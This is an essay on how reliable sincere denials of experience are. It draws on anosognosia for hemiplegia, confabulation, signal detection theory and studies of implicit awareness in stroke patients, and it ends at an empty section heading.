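# Confabulation, anosognosia and the reliability of verbal denials of experience

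## What does a verbal denial claim, and how could it be wrong?

Neurologists and psychologists have collected many cases in which people sincerely tell an examiner something false about themselves. Two invented examples show the difference between denying a deficit and denying an experience. A patient whose left arm no longer moves after a stroke tells the doctor, "My arm is fine." A laboratory volunteer says, "I saw nothing," after a picture flashes on a screen for a fraction of a second. Both speakers may be honest and confident, and either may be wrong. The doctor can check the patient's denial by asking the patient to lift the arm, but nobody else can directly observe whether the volunteer had an experience.

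Someone can be wrong about a paralysed arm, but it doesn't follow that they can be wrong about a faint picture. That conclusion needs a further premise, which isn't obviously true.

An experience, as the term is used here, is a state that there is something it is like to be in, such as seeing red or feeling pain. Michel's *Calibration in Consciousness Science* uses this phrase, from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, to distinguish conscious seeing from unconscious perception, in which the brain registers a picture but this feels no different from registering nothing. Introspection is how a person forms judgements about their own current mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) counts the judgement that one's arms feel crossed as introspective, but not the judgement that they are crossed, although the two usually occur together.

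When a patient with a paralysed arm says "My arm is fine", the judgement is non-introspective. If the patient's brain produces a vivid feeling of the arm rising whenever the patient tries to raise it, the patient has introspected correctly but drawn a false conclusion about the arm. If the patient instead feels the arm lying still but overlooks that feeling, introspection has failed too. The words and the paralysis are the same in both cases.

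Which of these happens in real patients is disputed. In the chapter *Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity*, the philosopher Tim Bayne discusses Levine's view that the sensory losses behind such denials are "never phenomenally immediate", so a patient has to discover them by observation and inference. If Levine is right, a patient could introspect perfectly and still not know about the loss. Bayne replies that paralysis or blindness ought to be obvious to anyone whose introspection works normally, though he grants that internally generated imagery might fill some of the gap.

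It also matters whether a person wrongly claims an experience or wrongly denies one. In Anton syndrome, a patient who is blind, usually from damage to the visual cortex, insists on being able to see. If that patient is wrong about experience at all, the mistake is to claim an experience that isn't there. The volunteer who did see the picture makes the opposite mistake, a false denial, which is a sincere denial of an experience that the person is having. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, cites Anton syndrome as a clear case in which nobody should trust the patient's report. That seems right, but a tendency to claim absent experiences is weak evidence of a tendency to make false denials.

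Both patients' condition is called anosognosia, which means being unaware of, or failing to acknowledge, one's own impairment after brain damage or disease. In 1899 the neurologist Gabriel Anton described a woman who took no notice of her complete loss of sight, although she complained a good deal about other things. Babinski (1914), in *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia*, coined the word for two patients who were or seemed to be unaware of their hemiplegia, paralysis of one side of the body. The definition deliberately covers both unawareness and failure to acknowledge. Gainotti (2026) notes in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* that Babinski left open whether such patients lacked the knowledge or had a motive for refusing it. We would learn little about introspection from a motivated refusal.

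Patients who deny an impairment often explain it away as well. Clinicians call this confabulation, a false account that a person gives without intent to deceive, often with confidence. The boundaries of the term are not settled. According to Hirstein's *Introduction* to a collection on the subject, German neurologists of the early 1900s used the word for the false memory reports of amnesic patients, and later writers extended it to people who deny paralysis or blindness. Hirstein defines confabulation by six conditions: the person claims something, believes it, and is confident of it; the thought is ill-grounded; and the person does not know that it is ill-grounded, but should.

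Hirstein's criteria for confabulation do not require the claim to be false, because an amnesic patient who has guessed the weekday wrongly four times may get it right on the fifth, with no better basis for that answer than for the others. Likewise, someone might say "I saw nothing" without good grounds and happen to be correct. Evidence that a speaker confabulates is therefore a reason to give the statement less weight, but it does not show that the statement is false.

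### From experience to words

Morales, in *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, models how a person gets from having an experience to judging that they have it. In this model, experiences vary in intensity, which Morales calls mental strength. Attending to an experience produces an introspective response, an internal quantity of evidence that is usually larger for stronger experiences. The person then compares this evidence with a threshold and judges that the experience is present or absent. Reporting that judgement in answer to a question, whether in words or by pressing a button, is a further step.

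A failure can occur before the chain begins, when the picture never produces an experience. The volunteer has then missed the picture, but "I saw nothing" is true. Much confusion comes from counting every missed object as a missed experience.

A person may have an experience and still deny it because the evidence it produces is too weak. The strength of this evidence varies from one occasion to the next, even when the experience is the same. In Morales's example, a patient with a toothache took strong painkillers an hour ago. The pain is now mild, and the patient honestly but wrongly judges that it has gone. On this model, the same error is possible with severe pain but should be rare, because severe pain normally produces far more evidence than a person needs to judge that they are in pain.

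The toothache is a thought experiment, so it shows only what the model permits. As evidence that the mechanism for introspection can break down, Morales cites work by Stephen Fleming and colleagues on patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex. These patients did a visual task as well as other people, but scored half as high on a measure of how well they could judge their own performance. Morales concedes that judging one's performance is not quite the same as introspecting an experience, but argues that ratings of confidence and ratings of visibility give almost identical results in practice. That makes the finding relevant, though it does not demonstrate a false denial.

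Even with the same evidence, a different threshold can change the answer. In a second version of the toothache case, the pain is just as mild, but the patient knows from earlier visits that painkillers take hours to remove such a pain completely. This patient needs less evidence to say "it still hurts", and correctly says so.

People are also often asked about an experience only after it has ended, so their answers depend on memory. In the Wada procedure, doctors anaesthetise one half of the brain for a few minutes before epilepsy surgery, which weakens the opposite side of the body. Bayne describes a study in which 27 of 31 patients, asked about fifteen minutes after the right half had been anaesthetised, failed to recall that their left arm had been weak. These patients forgot a deficit, but someone who says "I felt nothing" after the event may likewise have forgotten an experience.

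The last source of error is reporting, because a person may introspect accurately and still give a misleading answer. Mckilliam notes that pressing the wrong button by accident does little harm, since these slips go both ways and average out over many trials. Differences in how people use words are worse because they persist across trials. One person may consistently say "brief glimpse" where another, having had the same experience, says "no experience". The wording of the question also affects the answers.

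Some philosophers argue that introspection cannot be mistaken, at least about simple sensations. On Brie Gertler's account, a person with a headache can attend to the throbbing and think "it is thus". The throbbing itself fixes what the thought is about, so the thought cannot be wrong. Even if this holds for affirmations, it gives little support to denials, because the thought "there is no pain" does not pick out a sensation that could fix its content in this way.

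Sydney Shoemaker's position does apply to denials, because it holds that a rational person who is in a mental state will, given certain background conditions, believe that they are in it. Morales answers that this principle ignores intensity, because it is plausible for extreme pain but much less so for very weak pain. A defender could reply that brain damage removes the background conditions, but the principle would then be useless in the cases where a doctor needs it.

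### Sensitivity and criterion

When a volunteer says "not seen", there are two readings, as Michel, in *The Old and New Criterion Problems*, explains. Perhaps there was no experience. Or perhaps there was a faint one, and it fell below the strength at which this cautious person is willing to say "seen". (If the volunteer only means "nothing I would swear to", there may be no introspective mistake at all.)

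Signal detection theory, which began as a way of assessing radar, keeps a person's caution apart from their ability to detect something. It needs two figures. The hit rate is how often people say yes when the thing is present. The false-alarm rate is how often they say yes when it is absent. From these come sensitivity, d′, which measures how well the responses separate presence from absence, and the criterion, c, which measures how much evidence the person requires before saying yes:

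d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The formulas assume that the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width whether the thing is present or absent. A c of zero favours neither answer, and a positive c, called a conservative criterion, favours answering "no".

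Inattentional blindness is the failure to report a plainly visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports experiments on about 25,000 people online, each of whom was given a single surprise trial and asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Unlike earlier experiments, these also put the question to some people when no extra object had appeared. In the fifth experiment, 71% of those shown an extra object said yes, as did 7.2% of those shown none. These rates give a response criterion (c) of 0.45, a clear bias towards answering no.

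The same figures put d′ at about 2.0. With that sensitivity and a neutral criterion, people would miss the object about 16% of the time, and in fact they missed it 29% of the time. So on this model nearly half of the "no" answers to a real object came from caution. (Each person answered only once, so the researchers had to pool the answers as though one observer had given them all.)

People may be this cautious for ordinary reasons. They may doubt that what they saw counts as unusual, fear that the next question will ask them to identify it, or worry that a yes will look like an admission that they weren't doing the task. Michel adds that, with faint stimuli generally, people who try to keep their false alarms below some fixed level have to become more conservative as the stimulus gets harder to detect. Most experiments on consciousness use faint stimuli, for which "not seen" is least informative.

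Researchers know when the object was on the screen, but nobody has an independent record of when the participant had the experience. The d′ from such an experiment therefore measures how well people detect objects. Morales's proposal to treat experiences as the signal applies the concepts of signal detection theory to introspection, but it doesn't supply the measurements needed to calculate d′ for experiences.

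Adjusting the criterion to correct for caution also will not reveal experiences that introspection cannot register at all, if such experiences exist. Michel compares a bathroom scale that always reads low with an accurate scale and an object too light to move it. Recalibration fixes the first scale but does not help the second detect the object.

### What a denial does to the probability

How far, then, should a sincere "no" lower one's confidence that an experience was present? Bayes' rule gives the answer once three figures are in hand: the prior probability of the experience, the chance of a denial if it is present, and the chance of a denial if it is absent. Writing E for the experience and D for the denial:

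P(E given D) = P(D given E) × P(E) ÷ [P(D given E) × P(E) + P(D given not-E) × P(not-E)]

Suppose the prior probability of the experience is 0.5, and people deny it 95% of the time when it is absent. If they deny it only 5% of the time when it is present, Bayes' rule gives 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.475), so a denial lowers the probability to 0.05 and almost settles the question. If they deny it half of the time when it is present, the result is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.475), or about 0.34, which is still too high to dismiss.

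In the first case d′ is about 3.3 and the criterion is neutral. A d′ that high doesn't by itself make denials trustworthy. A second person could have the same d′ but a criterion so conservative that they too miss half of their experiences. They would almost never report an experience that isn't there, yet when they denied having one, the probability that they had it would still be about a third. The reliability of a denial depends on how often the person says no with and without the experience, and a person with a high threshold can often say no to experiences they have, even if their d′ is high.

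The probability that the experience is present after a denial also depends on the prior. If there were strong independent reason to expect the experience, enough for a prior of 0.9, a denial would lower the probability to about 0.32 under the better set of figures, where only 5% of experiences are denied, and to about 0.83 under the worse set. If a denial is equally likely whether or not the experience is present, as it would be for a speaker with no access to the state, it doesn't change the probability.

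All of these inputs can vary within one person. The chance of a false denial will differ between a severe pain and a faint one, between an immediate answer and a late one, and between a healthy brain and a damaged one. Patients who deny paralysis, blindness or pain, and healthy people who misreport what they saw or why they acted, can provide evidence about these chances. But a patient's mistake about an arm is relevant only if the patient was also mistaken about what they were feeling.

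## What do patients who deny their paralysis say, and why?

In 1998, Anna Berti and colleagues published an interview with C.C., an 80-year-old woman whose left side was paralysed after a stroke in the right half of her brain. C.C. knew which hospital she was in, but said she was there because she had fallen and bumped her right leg. She said that her left arm and leg ached a bit and that she could move the arm. The examiner held up a finger on C.C.'s right and asked her to touch it with her left hand. C.C. didn't move. When the examiner asked whether she had touched the finger, she said she had.

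Bayne recounts in *Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity* that the examiner later asked C.C. to clap. She raised her right hand to the middle of her body, moved it as if it were striking the left, and seemed perfectly satisfied with the result. When the examiner pointed out that there had been no sound, she replied, "I never make any noise."

C.C. was wrong about what her arm could do, about what it had just done, and about what it was doing as she spoke. An explanation of her condition, anosognosia for hemiplegia, has to account for all three errors.

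### Diagnosis and frequency

Doctors usually diagnose the condition by interview. On a common scale, which Bisiach and colleagues introduced in 1986, patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis when asked a general question about their health, and 1 if they mention it only when asked about the limb. They score 2 if they admit it only after the examiner demonstrates it, and 3 if they never admit it.

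*The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) reports estimates from 15% to 54% for how common the condition is after right-hemisphere damage. Part of the spread comes from whether researchers count a score of 1, since a patient who doesn't mention a weak arm may be more bothered by something else, such as pain. The range falls to between 10% and 32% when researchers count only scores of 2 and 3, according to *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025).

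How often patients deny their paralysis also depends on when they are asked. Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, studied 58 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and weak left arms. By the stricter definition, 32% of those examined about three days after the stroke had anosognosia, compared with 18% after a week and 5% after six months. (The last figure is one patient out of 19, because most of the others could not be examined again.) From patients' descriptions of the onset of the stroke, the researchers estimated that about 60% had been unaware of their paralysis in the first hours. One remembered feeling calm and thinking that everything was OK. Such recollections are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, most patients are unaware of their paralysis just after a severe stroke.

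Antoniello and Gottesman (2019), in *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, followed 29 right-hemisphere patients, all of whom denied their paralysis at the first examination. They were able to re-examine 22 within a week, and 15 of these (68%) acknowledged their paralysis. Beccherle and colleagues warn that patients given the same interview repeatedly can learn which answers the doctor expects, so some of this recovery may be superficial.

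An interview also requires a patient who can talk. The left hemisphere handles most language in most people, so a left-sided stroke that paralyses the right arm often damages speech too. Simioni and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of patients with left-hemisphere damage and found that 145 of the 640 patients were not tested, mostly because of language loss. Across the group studies, between 3.6% and 50% of tested patients had anosognosia.

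In one of these studies, Cocchini and colleagues tried two methods on 42 patients. A standard interview was usable with 20 of them and identified anosognosia in 10%. A second test, in which patients look at drawings of everyday actions and mark on a scale how well they could perform them, was usable with 30 and identified anosognosia in 40%. Language loss may not explain the whole difference, because the tests measure different things, and someone may admit to a weak arm yet overrate their ability to open a bottle. Still, the belief that anosognosia results almost entirely from right-hemisphere damage is based partly on which patients doctors were able to question.

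### Is the denial motivated?

In the 1950s Weinstein and Kahn proposed that such patients are unconsciously protecting themselves from unbearable news. Their evidence came from relatives, who said the patients with anosognosia had often coped by denial before they fell ill, according to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Formica and colleagues, 2022). The patients' current behaviour may have influenced the relatives' accounts. Vocat and colleagues gave patients questionnaires on mood, anxiety and optimism, and found no relation between any of these and the severity of the denial.

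Some patients also deny one deficit while acknowledging another. In a study by Jehkonen and colleagues, which Gainotti summarises in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (2023), 10 of 57 patients knew that they were weak on one side but didn't know that they had spatial neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space. Two others were aware of the neglect but not the weakness. If denial protects patients from bad news, it's hard to see why someone would accept a paralysed arm but reject a problem with attention. Bayne makes the same point about Anton's patient, who denied being blind but admitted her difficulties with language. If the theory allows that different people dread different losses, it fits any pattern of denial.

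Motivation is even harder to reconcile with the effects of stimulating the balance organs, which doctors do by running water into the ear. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* (2020) describes three patients who showed signs of anosognosia beforehand. One of them, when asked to move his left hand, grabbed it with his right and shook it. After the stimulation, all three were fully aware of their deficits. The sample is small, but earlier researchers had reported the same temporary recovery, and the stimulation is unlikely to have removed a wish to deny the paralysis.

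Emotion seems to play some part. In *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2014), Besharati and colleagues found that inducing negative emotion made patients more aware of their paralysis, whereas inducing positive emotion did not. If denial protected patients from distress, we might expect more distress to strengthen it. Motives may contribute in some patients, but I don't expect a theory based on them to explain most cases.

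### Intended and actual movement

Other theories start from how people normally know they have moved. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of that command to predict how the movement will feel, then compares the prediction with the signals from the limb. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou (2010), in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, explain that awareness of moving depends mainly on the prediction. The signals from the limb matter most when they differ from it, because that is how the person notices that something has gone wrong.

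This process could fail in several places. Kenneth Heilman proposed that the patient never forms an intention to move the paralysed arm, so there is no prediction for the arm's stillness to contradict and the patient notices nothing wrong. Chris Frith and colleagues proposed instead that the intention and the prediction are normal, but the signals from the arm are missing or neglected. Berti's group also thinks the intention is normal, but places the damage in the comparison between the prediction and those signals. Berti, Garbarini and Pia (2015) write in *Action Generation, Intention, and Agency in Motor and Body Awareness Deficits* that a normal intention can then lead patients to believe falsely that they have moved.

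Heilman's theory explains why C.C. might not notice that her arm was still, but it doesn't easily explain why she said she had touched the finger.

Early studies recorded muscle activity in single patients to find out whether people who deny their paralysis intend to move. Healthy people who squeeze something with one hand tense the chest muscles on both sides. Heilman and colleagues reported a patient with anosognosia who tensed neither side when trying to squeeze with his weak hand, which suggests that he had formed no intention. Berti's group objected that this man could squeeze a little, so he may not have been truly paralysed. When they asked another patient to reach with her paralysed left arm, a muscle at the back of her neck on that side did tense.

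When healthy people draw straight lines with one hand while drawing circles with the other, the lines bulge into ovals, because the plan for one hand interferes with the other. In *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012) used this effect to test three patients with anosognosia. They blindfolded the patients and asked them to draw lines with the healthy right hand and, at the same time, circles with the paralysed left. The left hand did not move, but the right hand's lines bulged about as much as those of healthy people moving both hands. Five paralysed patients who knew they were paralysed showed no such effect.

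That is good evidence that the three patients were planning to draw circles, since making up a story about the left hand would not bend a line drawn by the right. It doesn't show that the planning caused the denial. The aware patients may not have tried to move a hand they knew was paralyzed.

It is also unclear whether the finding extends to everyone with the condition. Antoniello and Gottesman asked their patients to grab the examiner's hand with their paralysed hand, and watched whether they leaned forward with effort. Only 10 of the 29 did, although the researchers may have missed weaker efforts.

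The same patients' answers are hard to explain if a feeling of movement sustains the denial. After the attempt to grab the hand, the examiner asked, "Did you do it?" Nine of the 29 patients (31%) claimed to have moved, 13 said they had not, and the rest were silent or gave answers the researchers could not classify. When asked to lift both arms, 12 of 24 (50%) claimed the left one had gone up. Many patients noticed that the arm had failed to move and still denied that it was paralysed. Six of the ten patients who claimed to have moved and repeated the task on another day changed their answer.

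### Forgetting and failing to check

Perhaps patients notice these failures but can't retain the insight. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe N.S., a 27-year-old man who still denied his paralysis more than a year after a head injury. When doctors asked him to lift the paralysed limbs, he strained hard and said with surprise, "oh, dear me, it's not moving", but his insight did not last.

The best-known evidence for a memory failure is the Wada study, in which most patients did not recall the weakness of their left arm once the anaesthetic had worn off. But a patient who never noticed the weakness would give the same answer as one who noticed it and forgot.

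Two findings from Carpenter and colleagues' study, *Awareness of and memory for arm weakness during intracarotid sodium amytal testing* (1995), suggest that many patients never noticed the weakness. More patients failed to recall weakness in the left arm than in the right. The researchers also showed patients items to remember while the arm was weak. Patients who failed to recall right-arm weakness tended to do badly at recognising these items, as one would expect if their memory was poor. Failure to recall left-arm weakness was not related to memory for the items.

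The other finding comes from patients questioned during the anaesthesia. *Anosognosia and asomatognosia during intracarotid amobarbital* (Meador and colleagues, 2000) reports that 23 of 32 patients thought both of their arms were in the air while the paralysed one lay on the table. These patients had no time to forget the paralysis, because it was still present when they answered. C.C. likewise claimed to be clapping while being questioned.

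Forgetting may still help to prolong the denial. Vocat and colleagues asked patients to rate their ability at simple tasks, such as combing their hair with the weak hand, before trying them, just afterwards and fifteen minutes later. Three days after the stroke, 69% overrated themselves beforehand, 54% just after failing and 47% at fifteen minutes. If patients were forgetting their failures, the last figure should have been higher than the second. A week after the stroke there was a hint of forgetting. The average overestimate fell from 1.7 points out of ten to 1.3 after the attempt, then returned to 1.7, and by then patients who were worse at remembering three words also tended to have more severe anosognosia. These changes are small, and I wouldn't rely much on them alone.

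Even if a patient has no evidence of the paralysis at one moment, plenty will come later from doctors, relatives and the arm itself. Two-factor theories, such as the one Davies and colleagues proposed in 2005, therefore add a second fault. The first fault removes the experience of paralysis or replaces it with a misleading one, and the second prevents the patient from checking the resulting belief and giving it up. C.C.'s remark about never making any noise fits this well. She accepted that there had been no sound, which would have alarmed most people who thought they were clapping, but she explained it away.

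Vocat's group found that anosognosia was more common in patients with more deficits. Three days after the stroke, it was present in 14 of 18 patients who had both severe neglect and a severe loss of position sense (the sense of where one's limbs are), in 8 of 16 who had one of these, and in 2 of 14 who had neither. But both deficits deprive a patient of evidence about the arm, so the result mostly supports the first factor.

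Evidence for the second factor is less consistent. Patients with more severe anosognosia were more often confused about time and place, and nurses rated them as confabulating more. However, they did no worse on tests of mental flexibility, and their estimates of how many words they could list in a minute were unrelated to how far they denied the paralysis. If these patients have a fault in checking beliefs, it seems to be specific to beliefs about movement.

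No single deficit was necessary or sufficient for denial. Eight patients with the worst possible score for position sense knew that they were paralysed. Most plausibly, different combinations of damage produce the same denial in different people, a view shared by Vocat's group and by Antoniello and Gottesman.

### What the patient may be right about

Most of these explanations don't require a failure of introspection. A patient who gets no signals from an arm, or who can't give up the belief that it works, may still know exactly what they are feeling. A patient who felt the arm lying still but overlooked the feeling would be relevant to false denials of experience. Such patients may be uncommon, because 93% of Antoniello and Gottesman's patients had lost some bodily sensation, and many may have had no such feeling to overlook. One of Vocat's patients is a better candidate, having denied the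 paralysis until the examiner demonstrated it, despite normal results on tests of position sense.

Some patients may instead feel a movement that isn't happening. If awareness of moving depends mainly on the brain's prediction of the movement, intending to raise a paralysed arm could feel much the same as raising it. Bayne reports that one patient who had recently recovered from anosognosia said, when asked to lift the arm, "It feels like it's rising, but it's not." If the patient had felt the same thing before recovering, "I raised it" would have been an accurate report of the experience even though the arm hadn't moved.

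It isn't clear how often patients who deny their paralysis feel the paralysed limb move. In Vocat's study, 26% of patients reported illusions of movement in the first days, and some of them were fully aware of their paralysis. When Antoniello and Gottesman pressed the nine patients who claimed to have grabbed the examiner's hand, two took the claim back. Two others described feeling the movement, and a third had felt the arm move but wasn't sure on which day. The remaining answers were vague or missing. The researchers suspect that many such claims are confabulations made without any feeling of movement. They may be right, but vague answers are weak evidence for this, since most healthy people would also struggle to describe what lifting an arm feels like.

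Other patients in the study used the right hand when asked to use the left, and didn't realise it. They could have felt a real movement and been mistaken only about which arm made it.

Four patients still claimed to have moved the arm after they had acknowledged that it was paralysed. Antoniello and Gottesman reasonably take them as evidence that a feeling of movement does not cause the denial, since the claims continued after the denial had ended. But these patients no longer had a belief in a healthy arm to defend. They may have said the arm had moved because that was how it felt.

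## Do patients who deny their paralysis know about it in some way?

Some patients who deny that an arm is paralysed still seem to take the paralysis into account. Bayne's *Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity* describes a patient who explains why her arm didn't move by insisting that "it has a cold". She hasn't admitted to being paralysed, but she would have no reason to make an excuse if she thought her arm worked normally. Neurologists use the term implicit awareness when a patient's behaviour shows signs of registering an impairment that the patient verbally denies.

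To test whether patients have some knowledge of a paralysis they deny, researchers ask them directly about the arm and record behaviour that should depend on whether they register the paralysis. They then look for patients whose answers and behaviour disagree. The choice of behaviour matters because a patient may act like someone who knows about the paralysis for reasons unrelated to the arm.

### Tasks that need two hands

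Some tests ask patients to lift a loaded tray, which a person with two good hands picks up by its ends and a person with one good hand has to support in the middle. Garbarini and Piedimonte (2013) state the assumption behind such tests, which is that patients who plan to do a two-handed task with one hand have covert knowledge of their impairment, and patients who approach it as if both hands worked do not.

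Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, tested 30 patients with right-hemisphere damage. The patients rated their ability to perform everyday actions, then did tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. Those with anosognosia tended to start as if they could use both hands, which was consistent with their denial. But the ratings and the behaviour did not always match, and feedback seemed to affect them differently.

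Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011) report results patient by patient in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*. They showed 12 patients with anosognosia a saucepan, a basin, a tray with six glasses, an umbrella and a wooden rod, and asked how many hands the patients would need to hold each one level. The patients said they could use both. They then picked up each object four times while the researchers measured where the good hand gripped it. A score of 0 meant the extreme right-hand end and 50 meant the middle, and the researchers counted an average above 25 as implicit awareness.

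Five of the 12 patients passed. Two others gripped the extreme right-hand end every time, as though the left hand were about to take the other side. The remaining five moved their grip inwards mainly for the umbrella or the rod, perhaps because a long object draws attention to the left. Five patients who had neglect of the left side but knew they were paralysed all gripped near the middle, which suggests that neglect alone doesn't explain gripping the right-hand end.

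These results are weaker than the count of five out of 12 makes them seem. Four of the five patients averaged between 25 and 29, about halfway from the end of the tray to the middle, whereas the aware patients with neglect averaged between 43 and 50. A patient may also have learned from the tray tipping on the first attempt, which requires no information about the left arm.

One of the five, T.D., answered every interview question about his arm and leg correctly, so his knowledge of the paralysis wasn't hidden. He was wrong only about everyday activities such as dressing. Another patient, P.S., showed the opposite mismatch. He acknowledged almost everything in the interview, but he always said he would lift the objects with both hands, and he gripped them near one end.

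The same 12 patients also attempted five two-handed actions, such as tying a knot and dealing cards, and judged their ability before, during and after each attempt. The earlier they recognised the problem, the higher they scored. Three patients met the researchers' threshold for emergent awareness, in which trying to act leads the patient to admit the deficit. The threshold was the top quarter of the group's own scores, so about three of the 12 would have met it however the group performed. The highest scorer, A.G., got 14 points out of 15, mostly by recognising the problem as soon as she was told to perform the action.

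A.G. and N.C. were the two patients who had gripped the extreme end of every object, and N.C. also showed emergent awareness. Across the group, scores on the two tasks correlated at −0.68, so patients whose grip suggested knowledge of the paralysis tended to admit less when they tried to act. Twelve patients are too few to make that figure precise, but it is hard to reconcile with a single store of hidden knowledge that patients express sometimes through their hands and sometimes through speech.

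D'Imperio, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2017), in *Modulating anosognosia for hemiplegia*, found that eight patients with anosognosia became more aware of their paralysis while attempting actions, especially dangerous ones such as cutting their nails with scissors. Attempting an action gives patients new evidence, so they may have been discovering the paralysis rather than revealing that they had known about it all along.

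A test that requires no movement avoids this problem. In *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*, Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala (2018) showed patients pairs of drawings, such as combing one's hair and folding a sheet of paper in half, and asked which task would be easier for them now. Healthy volunteers averaged 241 points out of 405, and 389 when they imagined having only one usable arm. Patients whose choices indicated unawareness averaged 236, so they chose much as people with two usable arms do.

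Nearly half of the patients who overrated their abilities on a direct questionnaire chose tasks in this test as if they had taken the bad arm into account. Of the 71 patients with usable results, 25% were unaware on both measures, 21% only on the questionnaire and 6% only on the drawings. In Ramachandran's earlier experiment, which inspired the test, patients instead consistently chose two-handed tasks, and Ramachandran concluded that they had no tacit knowledge of their paralysis.

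The difference may be partly due to which patients took part. Thirty of the 73 patients recruited for the drawing test could still partly move the weak arm, and overestimating what a weak arm can do is a milder error than denying paralysis. Some of the patients were also in the 2010 group, so the two studies are not independent.

Beccherle and colleagues describe a larger assessment of 131 stroke patients, in which implicit and explicit awareness also formed separate factors. It seems safe to conclude that what patients say about the arm doesn't always predict how they behave.

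### Sentences about paralysis

People respond more slowly when material is distracting, and this can happen whether or not they admit that the material concerns them. Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, used this effect to test 14 patients with paralysis after right-hemisphere strokes, seven of whom had anosognosia. The patients had to finish sentences with a word that didn't fit. In the standard version of the task, someone might complete "London is a very busy …" with "banana". This requires suppressing the obvious answer, which is harder if the sentence is upsetting or otherwise takes up attention.

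Some of the sentences were related to paralysis, some were about other unpleasant subjects and some were neutral. The researchers measured how much each kind of unpleasant sentence slowed the patients compared with the neutral ones. Relative to the aware patients, those with anosognosia were slowed more by the sentences related to paralysis than by the other unpleasant ones. Yet when they rated how far the same sentences applied to them, they denied that the paralysis-related ones applied. Six of the seven patients with anosognosia showed this mismatch individually.

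The comparison with other unpleasant sentences rules out a general sensitivity to bad news. The comparison with aware patients helps control for exposure, since everyone on a stroke ward hears a lot about paralysis. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes an earlier experiment by Nardone and colleagues, in which words related to paralysis distracted patients with anosognosia more than healthy people. That result is less informative because the healthy people had no such exposure.

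But the slowing doesn't show that these patients represented their own arms as paralysed. Doctors and relatives keep telling them that they are paralysed, and that constant disagreement could by itself make the subject distracting. Aware patients have no such disagreement. The researchers prefer the view that the patients had stored information about their disability, which King's College London's *Unconscious interference without conscious re-representation* (2010) describes as "unconsciously laid down in their memories". Even on this view, the experiment isn't evidence that the patients had an experience they failed to report.

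### Questions about the examiner

Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, found a mismatch between patients' spoken answers to two versions of a question. They asked 64 patients with paralysis after a stroke to rate ability at two-handed tasks from zero to ten. The first-person version, which Beccherle and colleagues quote, began "In your present state, how well, compared with your normal ability, can you …" and named a task such as tying a knot. The third-person version asked how well the examiner would manage "If I were in your present state".

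Some patients overrated their own ability to tie a knot but did not overrate how well the examiner could tie it if he or she were in the same state. A patient who believes that both arms work should expect the examiner to tie it easily too, so a low rating for the examiner seems to require some information about the patient's actual state. Marcel and colleagues call this split awareness of a single aspect of the paralysis.

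Perhaps patients can guess the right answer from the third-person question, since doctors don't usually ask what it would be like to be in someone's state unless something is wrong. However, both versions contain the words "present state", so that phrase alone can't explain the difference. A patient could also be repeating what the doctors have said about the arm without believing it. The patient would then still have information about the paralysis, but it would have come from other people.

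A later study, *Awareness is in the eye of the observer*, confirmed in both group and individual results that patients were more aware of their own paralysis when questioned in the third person. In its second experiment, patients answered questions about someone playing the part of a patient, and the wording made no difference. This suggests that third-person wording affects how patients judge themselves and doesn't simply make them more pessimistic about anyone with a disability.

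Patients don't need to know about their own paralysis to recognise it in someone else. Moro and colleagues seated another patient with paralysis in a wheelchair in front of 11 patients who denied their own, and asked what that person could do. Four were wrong only about themselves, but seven also made mistakes about the other patient. Those seven may have been wrong partly because they had trouble working out what paralysis prevents people from doing.

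### Cold water in the ear

Some patients who deny their paralysis become aware of it after doctors run water into one of their ears, so they might seem to have known about it all along. Doctors use cold water in the ear opposite the damaged half of the brain, usually the left ear, or warm water in the ear on the same side. Beschin (2012) cites cases from three groups, published between 1987 and 1998, in which patients became more aware of their paralysis and their neglect improved at the same time. The recovery usually lasts minutes or hours, and then the denial returns.

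The brain damage hasn't healed in that time, so whatever the patient needs in order to be aware of the paralysis must have survived it. Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, treat the possibility of changing awareness in this way as a clue to how consciousness is organised. But the patient needn't have known about the paralysis before the water went in. If the stimulation restores attention to the left side of the body, the patient may notice for the first time that the arm isn't moving.

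The improvement in awareness after negative emotion is more informative, because the patients got no new evidence about the arm. In *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, researchers induced the emotion by criticising patients' answers on a word test unrelated to movement. The criticism might have made them more modest about everything. If it didn't, they must already have had some information about the arm, or been able to get it as soon as someone asked.

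### What kind of knowledge is it?

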